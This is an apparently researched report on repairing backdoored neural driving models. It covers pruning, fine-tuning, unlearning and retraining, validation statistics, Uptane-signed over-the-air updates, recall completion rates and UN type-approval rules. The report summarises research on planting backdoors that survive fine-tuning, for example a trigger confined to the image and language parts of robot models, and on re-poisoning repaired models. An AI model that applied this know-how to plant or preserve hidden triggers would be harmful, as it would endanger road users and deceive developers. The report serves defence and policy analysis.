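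A pruned backdoor can also return. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about images. After pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the attack back to a high success rate. A method that instead removed the backdoor's characteristic directions from the weights kept the attack from returning for much longer. Carmakers keep training their models on new recordings, so if 50 poisoned clips remain in the dataset, the next routine training run could undo the repair without any further action by the attacker.

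### Training the backdoor away

Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little longer on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. It takes a fraction of the original training time. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) measured 12.4 minutes to fine-tune a small model on one desktop GPU and 70.1 minutes to retrain it from scratch. Researchers usually assume the defender can use 5% of the original training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) warns that repair depends heavily on having enough suitable clean data. A carmaker that has just discovered poisoned recordings can't be sure which 5% to trust.

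The backdoor in Liao and colleagues' lane detectors mostly survived 50 rounds of fine-tuning. The evidence is worse for vision-language-action models. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robot arms and found that fine-tuning changes the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They therefore planted a backdoor only in the image and language parts, with a blue mug as the trigger. After users had fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time in simulation and 79.8% on a real arm. The success rate of an older attack, BadVLA, fell to 31.7% in the same simulation. When Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in the parts that change most, only 10.8% of attacks survived.

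Those users were adapting the model to new tasks, not trying to remove a backdoor. A defender could train the stable parts harder, though this would take longer and might reduce accuracy. The attack could also work on driving models, which are often built from the same kinds of parts. Going back to an earlier release may not remove the backdoor, since every release fine-tuned from the same tampered model could contain it.

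In targeted unlearning, the developer adds the trigger to clean images, labels them correctly, and trains the model on them until the trigger no longer has any effect. A reconstructed trigger can be enough. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), unlearning with one cut the attack success rate on a vision-language classifier to below 10%, using only a small labelled dataset. Other methods use adversarial inputs that imitate a trigger.

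The table gives averages from *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* over ten attacks on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The last column shows how often the attack worked after an attacker briefly retrained the repaired model on poisoned examples.

| Repair | Accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after renewed poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| Pruning (ANP) | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
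| Pruning (RNP) | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| Unlearning with a reconstructed trigger (BTI-DBF) | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Unlearning with adversarial inputs (SAU) | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| Unlearning with adversarial inputs (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU looks better than pruning until somebody poisons the model again, so a low attack success rate right after a repair is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. BI-BAU, the method the paper proposes, lasts far better. But it cut accuracy from 95.2% to 87.1% on a vision transformer, a type of network closer to those in new driving models.

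The last row is the most useful for a carmaker. With the real trigger, a developer can remove the backdoor more completely than with the other methods and lose the least accuracy. A few good clips from the fleet may therefore help more than a better algorithm. The same clips would supply the image pairs that FIRE needs to serve as a stopgap.

Unlearning is fairly quick. The methods timed in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* took between 2.5 and 14.2 minutes, though they were tested on general forgetting, not backdoor removal. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) reports that various methods take 0.2% to 24.7% of the original training time, which would be 2 to 247 GPU hours for a model that took 1,000 GPU hours to train. The fastest methods include no step to repair the damage they do to the rest of the model.

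### Retraining without the bad data

Full retraining takes the most computing of any repair but, in principle, removes the backdoor most completely. The developer removes the poisoned recordings and trains a new model without them. In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), which tested small classifiers, the backdoor's success rate fell to about the 10% expected from chance after retraining or good unlearning, but stayed at about 18% after fine-tuning. Driving models need far more computing than these classifiers. Even 1,000 GPU hours, the figure for a supernet, would take about five days on the eight GPUs that Oygenblik and colleagues used. A large company can shorten the wait with more GPUs.

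Finding the bad data is harder because training sets are too large for anyone to inspect every sample, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. The image-forensics detectors that Liao and colleagues tried also missed almost all of their doctored road images. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* therefore rejects the usual practice of judging other repairs against retraining. Retraining is the right standard when a developer deletes data for privacy reasons and knows exactly what to delete, but not when some of the corrupted data remain undiscovered.

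Retraining also has to start from a point before the backdoor was introduced. If the backdoor came with a checkpoint, the developer needs a different checkpoint, because further training on new driving data may leave the backdoor in place. Clues from the fleet also help, because a developer who knows the trigger can search the recordings for it. When the source of the tampering is unknown, nobody can promise a complete repair. After several years of IARPA's programme, Reese and colleagues still describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

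### Validating the repaired model

A repair to one behaviour can change others because every scene uses many of the same weights. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the output for scene x changes by roughly

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. In an invented model with two weights, the sensitivities are (1, 0) for a scene with the trigger and (0.1, 1) for an ordinary one. A change of (−2, 0) moves the first output by −2, as intended, but also moves the second by −0.2. To leave ordinary driving alone, the developer needs a change whose effects cancel out in ordinary scenes. Here (−2, 0.2) would work, because it still moves the first output by −2 but moves the second by 0.1 × (−2) + 1 × 0.2 = 0. A real repair has to achieve this for a vast number of ordinary scenes at once. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* argues that some interference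 is unavoidable when an attack relies on much the same features as normal recognition.

Average accuracy can hide the damage a repair does to individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy on each class before and after repair. If all C classes are equally common and a repair lowers accuracy on one by δ points without changing the others, the average falls by only δ/C. With 43 traffic signs, a 29-point loss on one sign lowers the average by 0.7 points, and small gains on other signs can cancel that drop. The table shows their results for GTSRB over three attacks, in percentage points.

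| Repair | Change in overall accuracy | Loss on the worst-hit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (failed against one attack) | +0.5 to +0.9 | 6 to 8 |
| Fine-Pruning | +0.9 to +1.8 | 5 to 14 |
| Pruning (ANP) | −0.3 to +0.4 | 7 to 14 |
| Distance-driven fine-tuning (D3) | +0.4 to +1.4 | 11 to 17 |
| Unlearning (I-BAU) | −1.0 to +0.7 | 16 to 29 |

Fine-Pruning raised overall accuracy every time but also made at least one sign harder to recognise. Rare signs have few test images, so chance may account for part of the largest losses. A developer can't easily guess which classes a repair has harmed. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the class the attacker had targeted was never the worst hit, and different repairs usually harmed different classes. A carmaker would need to test each kind of sign, road user and manoeuvre separately, with enough examples of each.

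The repaired model also needs tests with the trigger, because a failed repair would pass checks on clean scenes, as the backdoor by Shuai and colleagues did. If the trigger is known, the developer can edit it into recordings. If the backdoor never succeeds in 300 varied clips, the developer can be 95% confident, by the statistical rule of three, that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. The developer can also retrain a copy of the repaired model on 50 poisoned examples. If the backdoor returns at once, the repair only suppressed it.

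Replaying recorded drives is the quickest test of ordinary driving. The new model processes the recordings, and engineers examine the scenes in which its path differs from the old model's. At ten frames a second and 74 ms per frame, 10,000 hours of driving take 7,400 GPU hours, or about three days on 100 GPUs. But the other cars in a recording can't react to the new path. A simulator can make them react, which exposes errors that build up over several seconds, though its images and simulated drivers are approximations. Road tests avoid these approximations but take much longer. Fifty test cars driving eight hours a day need 25 days to cover the same 10,000 hours.

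At an average of 50 km/h, that is 500,000 km. If the cars had no serious failure over that distance, the same statistical rule would exclude only a rate above about one per 167,000 km. Road tests of this length can reveal a common new fault but not a rare one, so a developer has to use replay and simulation for most rare situations. Carmakers publish little about how long these steps take, and the times reported in the repair papers, in minutes and hours, cover only the change to the weights. On these rough figures, validation takes longer than any repair except full retraining, and it has to start again if it reveals a new fault.

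## How does a repaired model reach every vehicle?

Even after a repaired model passes its tests, some countries require permission to install it in cars, and the manufacturer has to decide how many vehicles get it first. After that, the remaining wait, T_install, depends on how quickly the file reaches each vehicle and when that vehicle can stop to install it.

### From the developer's server to the car

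Uptane is an open standard for vehicle software updates. It adapts The Update Framework, a general design for protecting software updates from tampering. In a system of this kind, a repaired model goes through nine stages:

1. The developer converts the model into a separate file for each type of vehicle computer in the fleet.
2. Authorised staff sign each file's details.
3. They publish the file and the signed details on a server.
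4. The vehicle reports its current software and downloads the new file.
5. It checks the signatures, and checks the file against the signed details.
6. It installs the file, normally while parked.
7. It restarts with the new model.
8. It confirms that the new model runs.
9. It reports the installed version to the manufacturer.

Conversion can undo part of a repair. Suppose a car's computer stores weights in steps of 0.1, and the repair moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.28. Both round to 0.3, so the weight stored in the car doesn't change. The developer therefore has to test every converted file with the trigger, not just the repaired model before conversion.

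The last stage matters because an installer can finish without installing the software. Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record Ford Hits 100 Safety Recalls This Year* (2025) describes a Ford system that could report success after a failed installation, so dealers returned cars they wrongly believed were fixed. Ford had to repeat dozens of recalls. Uptane would make this mistake harder because each computer signs a version report containing a hash of the software actually installed. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

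### How the car checks an update

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Uptane divides signing among four roles with separate keys, so stealing one key doesn't give a thief control of the whole system. The Targets role signs each file's name, size and hash. The Snapshot role signs a list showing which versions of those details belong together, and the Timestamp role signs a notice identifying the latest list. The Root role issues the other roles' keys and can revoke them.

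Everything these roles sign carries a version number and an expiry date. The table shows how the car uses them against several kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker tries | How the car resists |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Install an older version with known faults | It rejects a version number lower than the last one |
| Freeze | Keep sending old details so that the car misses a repair | It rejects details that have expired |
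| Mix-and-match | Combine files that don't work together | It checks the versions against the Snapshot list |
| Fast-forward | Set a version number so high that real updates look old | It deletes the stored Snapshot and Timestamp details once the manufacturer replaces those keys |
| Endless data | Fill the car's storage | It stops downloading at the signed file size |

Uptane also splits the work between two servers. Staff upload files to the Image repository, which changes fairly rarely. The Director repository automatically looks up each vehicle in a database and signs a list of files for that vehicle. The computer that downloads updates for the rest of the car accepts a file only if both servers give the same length and hash for it.

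An attacker who controls only the Director can choose among files that the manufacturer has already signed but can't add a new one. The attacker could still keep signing lists that name the model the car already runs, so the car would find nothing to install. If that model has a backdoor, this could keep it in service after the repair is ready.

### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the model behaves. If a dishonest annotator poisons the training data, the developer unknowingly trains a backdoored model, tests it on ordinary driving and signs it. Every car then correctly verifies the signature and installs the model.

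The Uptane standard explicitly excludes from its scope malicious code inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software. It recommends combining Uptane with tools such as in-toto, which checks who carried out each step of the build. Uptane also lets a manufacturer require signatures from several roles, such as builders and testers. One insider then could not release a model alone, but the signatures wouldn't stop a backdoor that neither group knew about.

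To plant a backdoor by compromising the update channel, an attacker would need to sign a tampered model in the Image repository and make the Director instruct cars to install it. Uptane's design assumes no attacker controls both the Image repository and the Director. Tampering with the model before it is signed is probably easier, because the manufacturer's own staff and servers would then sign it and send it to cars.

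A manufacturer that suspects its update channel has been compromised should replace the keys before it sends a repair. Otherwise an attacker could withhold the repair or follow it with another tampered model. A car accepts a new set of Root keys only if enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys have signed it.

### Two copies of the model

A car that loses power while overwriting its only driving model may not be able to drive itself afterwards. Many devices avoid this problem by having two storage partitions, each large enough for a complete copy of the software. The car runs from partition A while it writes the new version to partition B. On restart it switches to B, and if B doesn't start properly, it goes back to A. The owner can use the car except during the restart and final checks.

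Storing the new version alongside the old one doubles the space required, so a 5 GB model needs 10 GB, and an older computer may not have the room. Uptane allows such a computer to overwrite its software directly, but recommends first saving a backup elsewhere, such as on another computer in the car.

When an update repairs a backdoor, the backup copy is the old model that still contains it, so if the new model fails to start, the car goes back to driving with the backdoor. The manufacturer has to decide in advance whether to allow this or have the car disable self-driving instead. After a successful restart, the car should replace the old copy with a second copy of the clean model.

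### Going back to an older model

Rollback protection conflicts with the simplest repair, which is to return to a clean earlier release. In Uptane, each release of a file has a counter, and the car rejects any file whose counter is lower than the last one it accepted. Suppose release 9 contains a backdoor and release 7 is clean. Release 7 may still be on the server with valid signatures, but a car running release 9 will reject it because the car can't distinguish an emergency return from an attack.

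The manufacturer can get around this by publishing the old weights as release 10. The file and its hash stay the same, so staff only have to sign new details with a higher counter. That could take minutes if the people who hold the keys are available. It takes longer if, for instance, the old model needs camera images in a format the car no longer produces, because the developer has to adapt and retest the model.

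A prepared emergency signing procedure is safer than letting cars switch back to an older model without a new signature. Switching without one would be faster, especially if a clean older copy were still on the spare partition, but an attacker who gained control of the switch could restore the backdoored model after the repair. The signing procedure adds little time compared with the weeks that many cars take to install an update.

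### How long the download takes

The download time follows from the file size and the speed of the connection:

time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

A model with 10 billion weights of 4 bits each occupies 5 GB. Downloading it takes about 13 minutes at 50 Mbit/s and over two hours at 5 Mbit/s. A complete software release would be larger, since it also contains other programs.

A fleet of 4,000 vehicles, about the size of Waymo's robotaxi fleet, would need 20 terabytes in total. The fleet estimate is based on a June 2026 recall that covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026). A million cars would need 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes). To send that in a day, the manufacturer's servers would have to deliver 463 gigabits a second, enough for about 9,300 cars to download at 50 Mbit/s at once. Over a week, the rate falls to 66 gigabits a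 second. A large company can rent that capacity, so network capacity doesn't explain why some cars wait for months.

### Sending only what has changed

A difference file contains only the parts of a file that differ from the previous version, and the car combines it with the copy it already has. Under Uptane, the Director uses the car's version report to choose the right difference file. The manufacturer needs one for every older version still in use on every type of computer, so four old versions on each of three types of computer require 12 files.

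This works well for ordinary programs, where an engineer may change a few lines and leave the rest alone. Retraining can change nearly every weight slightly. How much the manufacturer can save then depends on how many weights still differ after rounding to 4 bits. Let q be the share that differ. If the changes are scattered at random and every new value is equally likely, even a perfect difference file needs on average at least

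−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + q log₂ 15

bits per weight. The first two terms are the cost of marking which weights changed. The last is the cost of giving each changed weight one of the 15 other values that 4 bits allow.

| Update to a 10-billion-weight model | Smallest size | Time at 50 Mbit/s | Total for a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 5 GB | 13 min | 5 PB |
| Difference file, 50% of weights changed | 3.7 GB | 10 min | 3.7 PB |
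| Difference file, 10% changed | 1.1 GB | 3 min | 1.1 PB |
| Difference file, 1% changed | 0.15 GB | 24 s | 0.15 PB |
| Small adapter | 0.16 GB | 25 s | 0.16 PB |

A model retrained from scratch has weights essentially unrelated to the old ones, so a difference file saves almost nothing. Light fine-tuning can allow a smaller file. If it moves each weight by a distance δ much smaller than the rounding step s, roughly δ/s of the stored weights change. For example, moving every weight by 1% of a step would change about 1% of the stored weights. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the image and language parts of their robot models, which suggests that such updates could be small. But their backdoor survived in those same parts, so a very small difference file may also mean that the repair has done very little.

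Ordinary tools for making difference files would do worse than the figures in the table, because they look for long identical stretches. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, so if 10% of the weights change at random, 19% of the bytes change, and the unchanged stretches between them average only about four bytes. The manufacturer would need a tool designed for model weights. Many 4-bit formats also store a shared scale for each group of weights, and changing that scale can alter the whole group.

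An adapter avoids this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small set of weights that correct the network's calculations. In a common design, the developer replaces a square table of weights W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns, and A has 16 rows, then B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. At the same ratio, an adapter for the whole model would have 78 million weights, or 0.16 GB at 16 bits each. While the car drives, reading the adapter from memory would add about 0.6 ms to each forward pass on NVIDIA's Thor, and the extra arithmetic would add more time.

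FIRE could provide an even smaller stopgap correction. A shift of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes about 8 kilobytes, which even a very weak signal can carry. Like an adapter, it leaves the tampered weights in the car, so the car still needs the full repaired model.

### Why cars install late

A car can usually download the repaired model in the background, but it can't replace its driving model while using it to drive. A private car is parked for most of the day, which should leave plenty of time for the installation. However, it may be in an underground garage without a signal, or have too little charge to install anything. Its owner may also keep postponing the installation, particularly if the on-screen message doesn't explain the danger.

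Uptane lists obstacles that make some cars harder to reach, including limits on mobile data, too little storage, long periods offline and parts the owner has replaced. If a replacement computer doesn't match the manufacturer's database, the Director may drop the car's request, and the car gets no update until somebody corrects the record. A car that has been offline for a long time can still catch up, but it must download and check each missed version of the Root keys in order.

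Many vehicles can't take a given update over the air. In the first quarter of 2026, only 15 of 39 US software recalls allowed a wireless fix, although those 15 covered 82% of the vehicles, according to AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026). For the rest, the owner has to visit a workshop or, in one arrangement that Uptane describes, install the update from a USB stick sent by post. A wireless update can also make a workshop visit necessary. RepairPal describes a Ford update to the anti-lock brakes that could cause a loss of power brake assistance, a fault that only a dealer could fix.

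### How many cars get the fix, and when

US manufacturers report their progress on each recall to NHTSA every quarter, so we can compare wireless and workshop repairs. Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance software covered 2,031,220 cars. Government Fleet reported that the wireless fix was due to start on or shortly after 12 December 2023. By the end of March 2024, the fix had reached 89.7% of the cars, according to the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

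Ram pickup owners had to take their vehicles to a dealer to have the stability control software updated. That recall covered 1,025,432 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V653* (2026). A Ford recall for brake software, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025), let owners get the update wirelessly or at a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026) gives the Ford recall's progress.

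| Approximate time since the fix began | Tesla, wireless | Ford, wireless or dealer | Ram, dealer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 weeks | – | 60% | 2% |
| 3–4 months | 90% | 72% | 17% |
| 6–7 months | 94% | 79% | 40% |
| 9–10 months | 98% | 92% | 53% |
| 12–13 months | 98% | – | 61% |
| 18 months | 99% | – | 68% |

The percentages are shares of all recalled vehicles. NHTSA's formula leaves out vehicles that have been scrapped, stolen or exported, or whose owners the manufacturer can't reach. Using that formula would raise the last Ram figure to 70%.

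The wording of a letter or a slow month at the dealers cannot explain a lead as large as Tesla's, but differences in the cars and their owners may explain part of it. In its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because vehicle age, parts supply and other factors differ. A second Tesla recall provides a partial check. It covered 194 cars with a wrongly fitted air bag, which no wireless update could fix. Tesla had repaired 56% of them by the third quarterly report and 76% by the eighth, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026). The wireless recall had reached 98% and 99% in the same quarters. The air-bag recall is small, but both recalls come from the same maker and period.

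The Ram recall is fairly typical of US recalls. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that the major manufacturers had repaired 62.1% of vehicles recalled between 2018 and 2022 by the fifth quarter. The average was about 80% when a remedy was ready within 60 days and about 50% when it took a year. A slow remedy may therefore leave more vehicles unrepaired, because some owners seem to lose interest. NHTSA can't verify the manufacturers' counts, and the faulty Ford installer is a reason not to treat them as exact.

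Even wireless updates take a long time to reach some cars. At the end of June, 5.6% of the Teslas were still waiting for the fix. If every car had had the same daily chance of installing it, the progress by March implies that only 1.6% would still have been waiting. The cars left over after the first few months were evidently harder to reach than the rest. Two years after the rollout began, 23,728 still didn't have the fix.

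### Robotaxis and private cars

An operator that owns its fleet avoids most of these obstacles. It doesn't need consent from individual owners, it knows where each vehicle is, and it can bring vehicles to a depot with power and a fast connection. If 100 robotaxis at a depot share a 10-gigabit-per-second link, all of them can download a 5 GB model in under seven minutes.

Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles affected by a software fault between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It released the update in increments, so the 12 days partly reflect caution. A repair can still take weeks when the company owns the vehicles. The fix for an earlier fault was in a release dated 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), but did not reach all 1,212 vehicles until 26 December, according to Fox Business' *Waymo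 recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* (2025).

These records give a rough value for T_install. If installations were spread evenly between reporting dates, the average vehicle waited about 6 days in Waymo's 2025 update. Counting only the waiting time in roughly the first year, the average was about 74 days in the Tesla recall and 240 days in the Ram recall. Vehicles still unrepaired after that would raise these averages. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles that each meet a trigger once in 1,000 days, a backdoor would take effect about 60, 740 and 2,400 times during waits of these lengths.

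A robotaxi drives for many more hours a day than a private car, which offsets some of the advantage of getting the repair sooner. If it met triggers ten times as often, a 6-day wait would be as dangerous as a 60-day wait in a private car. But the operator can keep each vehicle in the depot until it reports that it is running the clean model, while a private owner may keep driving with the old one.

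## When do type-approval rules allow a repaired model to be installed?

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer can't change certain software in a car it has already sold until an authority agrees. The wait for that agreement is T_permit.

Type approval requires an authority to approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells the vehicle. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints (a Technical Service), examines documents and tests a sample vehicle. The manufacturer may then build any number of vehicles that match the sample. Under a UN agreement of 1958, countries write shared regulations for systems such as steering and brakes, and recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer needs only one authority's approval for each system. The US and China are outside that agreement. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no permission to send out a repair.

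Type approval suits products that do not change after sale, so software updates are difficult to accommodate. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that type-approval law covers a design, but a registered car also falls under its country's registration law. One open task Zastrow listed was to harmonise these national laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect their approval. In November 2025 a UN workshop was still discussing how to number approval extensions for software updates, according to a list of meeting papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rule-making.

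### What Regulation No. 156 requires

The main rules for updates are in *UN Regulation No 156*, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) brought into force in January 2021. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction" (original wording reproduced in Glama's *un-r156.json*). A neural network's weights are digital data, so a new set of weights is a software update even if the program code doesn't change. An adapter is also a software update, as is an 8-kilobyte correction of the kind FIRE would use.

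A manufacturer must first have a software update management system (SUMS), a set of processes that an authority audits. Before each update, these processes have to

- identify the vehicles that should receive it, and check that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software
- find any other systems that depend on the updated one
- assess whether the update affects a type-approved system
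- assess whether it adds, alters or disables a function
- record its purpose, its effects and confirmation that it passed its tests.

The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes its audits in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Its staff examine the management system and interview the people involved. An approval authority also tests a sample vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has done what its documents describe. If the manufacturer passes, the authority grants a certificate for up to three years, and can check it at any time and withdraw it. The audit covers how the manufacturer works rather than each later update, so it adds nothing to T_permit when a repair becomes urgent.

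The agency names ISO 24089, an international standard for software update engineering, as the closest match to the regulation. UN guidance refers to the standard to help manufacturers and auditors interpret the requirements, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) notes that this guidance isn't mandatory.

The regulation also requires the vehicle to have enough power to finish an installation and to recover if the installation fails. If installing while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must either restore the previous version or go into a safe state. A manufacturer repairing a backdoor may therefore choose the safe state over restoring the compromised model.

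Before installation, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it takes, which functions won't work during installation and how to install it safely. The stated purpose "could include" how critical the update is, so the manufacturer may leave that out. This is a weakness for urgent repairs because many owners postpone installation. The regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to get the user's consent, and it doesn't oblige an owner to install anything.

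In the EU, Regulation No. 156 has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types that receive updates affecting approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to new types generally. Since 7 July 2026, it has also covered newly built vehicles of older types that receive such updates. Great Britain began with new types only, on 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). Many older cars therefore have no approval under the regulation, and the permission they need for an update depends more on national law.

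### Where a retrained driving model falls

The path from a finished repair to permission has up to five steps:

1. The manufacturer lists the approved systems that the update could affect.
2. For each one, it asks whether the update changes anything that the approval rests on. That can be a function, an entry in the documents it filed, or test results that "no longer cover the vehicle".
3. If nothing changes, it records its reasons and sends the update. No authority has to reply first.
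4. If something does change, it notifies the authority that granted the approval. The authority can accept that the design still complies or ask for a further test report from the Technical Service.
5. The authority confirms the approval, extends it to cover the changed design, or refuses. A design that has changed too much to count as the same type needs a new approval.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) also requires a manufacturer to tell the approval authority "without delay" about changes to the details on file. A change is a revision if it needs no new tests and an extension if it does.

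The manufacturer takes the first three steps alone. It decides whether its own update needs permission, and an authority may only examine that decision later, in the records. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to conclude that the update changes nothing relevant.

For a retrained driving model, the hardest question is whether the old test results still cover the car. The weights determine how the car drives, so a test drive with the old weights is poor evidence about the new ones. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the new model changes nothing, because its function, size and shape are the same, it has passed the same tests, and the documents may not mention individual weights. But in Song and colleagues' comparison of repairs, overall accuracy on traffic signs could rise while one sign became harder to recognise, which supports the stricter reading that the old results no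 longer apply.

No authority has had to rule on a backdoored model, because nobody has found one in a car on the road. The table gives the most likely route for each kind of repair, based on the wording of the regulation.

| Repair | Do the old test results still apply? | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier approved release | Yes, if it works with the car's other current software | Manufacturer's own assessment, or a notification |
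| Small correction or adapter on top of the old weights | Partly | Notification, perhaps with a few tests |
| Fine-tuned or pruned model | Doubtful | Notification and a further test report |
| Model retrained from scratch | Hardly | Extension, with tests |
| Repaired model that also gains a new function | Not for the new function | Extension or new approval |
| Update that switches self-driving off | Yes, for ordinary steering and brakes | Own assessment, or a notification if the law defines the function |

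The fifth row is a good reason not to combine a repair with other improvements. If a manufacturer adds motorway lane changes to an urgent repair, the authority has more to examine and the cars wait longer for the repair.

The regulation explicitly covers updates that disable functions (last row), even though switching a function off looks safe, because another system may depend on it. A robotaxi operator can avoid needing such an update by keeping its vehicles in the depot.

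The number of approvals a repair affects also depends on how the driving software is designed. In a modular car, the developer may be able to replace the lane detector without changing the emergency brake. If one network does the steering, lane-keeping and braking, new weights can affect the approvals for all three. An independent radar brake also helps, because its software and approval stay the same when the driving model changes.

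### A number for the approved software

Authorities and roadside inspectors need to know which software a car is running. Regulation No. 156 therefore introduced the RXSWIN, an identification number for the software relevant to approval under a given UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation No. 79, on steering. Anyone with the right equipment can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions it covers and their hashes or similar check values.

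The RXSWIN may not show whether a car has received a repair. The manufacturer has to change the number only if the new software leads to an extension or a new approval. If an authority accepts a retrained model without extending the approval, a car with the backdoored model and a car with the clean one can show the same RXSWIN. To tell them apart, an inspector needs the exact software version, and preferably the hash.

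In the original regulation, the RXSWIN was optional. A manufacturer could instead declare the software versions to the authority and keep the declaration up to date. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) describes an early draft of new rules that would have made the RXSWIN compulsory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without one by 2028. It also records that WP.29, the UN's vehicle forum, adopted the resulting 01 series of amendments in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. No country objected within the following six months, so the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). A "series" of amendments is a new edition of the requirements, and the earlier edition can remain valid for existing approvals.

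According to an explanatory paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the new edition requires a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles to assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses during the update, except for systems it never plans to update. A single network that steers, keeps the lane and brakes could therefore need several RXSWINs and several registers for one file of weights.

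The individual regulations also need matching provisions, and governments and carmakers have argued over them for much of 2026. In February, France presented a review of these regulations to a UN working group. The carmakers' association OICA doubted that adding the RXSWIN to every regulation was worthwhile and warned of circular references to Regulation No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). France replied that WP.29 had asked for the work but set no specific deadline.

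The proposal now covers 13 regulations, among them those on steering, emergency braking, automated lane-keeping and driver assistance. Two of its provisions would help a manufacturer repair older cars, judging by the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026):

- If the rules or the hardware for new cars have changed, the manufacturer could get a separate approval for the software of cars already registered, without repeating tests where possible.
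- It could still extend an approval for registered cars after it has stopped building the model.

Without the second provision, a manufacturer that repaired a backdoor in a discontinued model could have no clear way to get the repair approved.

The working group had not settled the text by its September 2026 session and deferred it to the next. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists the revisions under discussion, which would drop Regulation No. 155 from the plan and remove a requirement that lane-keeping and driver-assistance systems comply with the 01 series. A different proposal, which the group adopted at the same session, goes to its final vote in March 2027, so the RXSWIN provisions are unlikely to take effect before the second half of that year.

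Carmakers and governments also disagree about which authority should do the checking. A manufacturer can currently get its SUMS certificate from one country and its type approval from another. Germany reported a case where this made assessment and enforcement difficult, and proposed that the same authority issue both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. Germany's concern is serious for urgent repairs, because the authority deciding on the repaired model may never have seen how the company tests its updates.

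### How soon must a manufacturer respond?

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, comes closest to setting a time limit for a repair. When a threat or vulnerability needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe". The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles continually, including after registration, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must report the results of this monitoring to the authority at least once a year.

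The regulation sets no deadline in days, so a manufacturer and an authority can disagree about whether two months is reasonable for a backdoor, and the text doesn't settle the dispute. There is a case for this flexibility, since a forged update that disables brakes needs a response within hours, while a flaw in the radio can wait. The annual report doesn't replace a deadline, because a backdoor would take effect 3,650 times between two reports in the running example of 10,000 vehicles and ten activations a day.

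Regulation No. 155 probably covers a poisoned model, though its drafters were thinking of more conventional attacks. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including software that somebody manipulated before the update process began, even though the process itself was intact. A model trained on doctored recordings fits that description well. However, the list doesn't name poisoned training data, and its countermeasure for this threat is a secure update procedure. Like Uptane's signatures, that procedure protects only the file, so a manufacturer could satisfy the list without examining its recordings.

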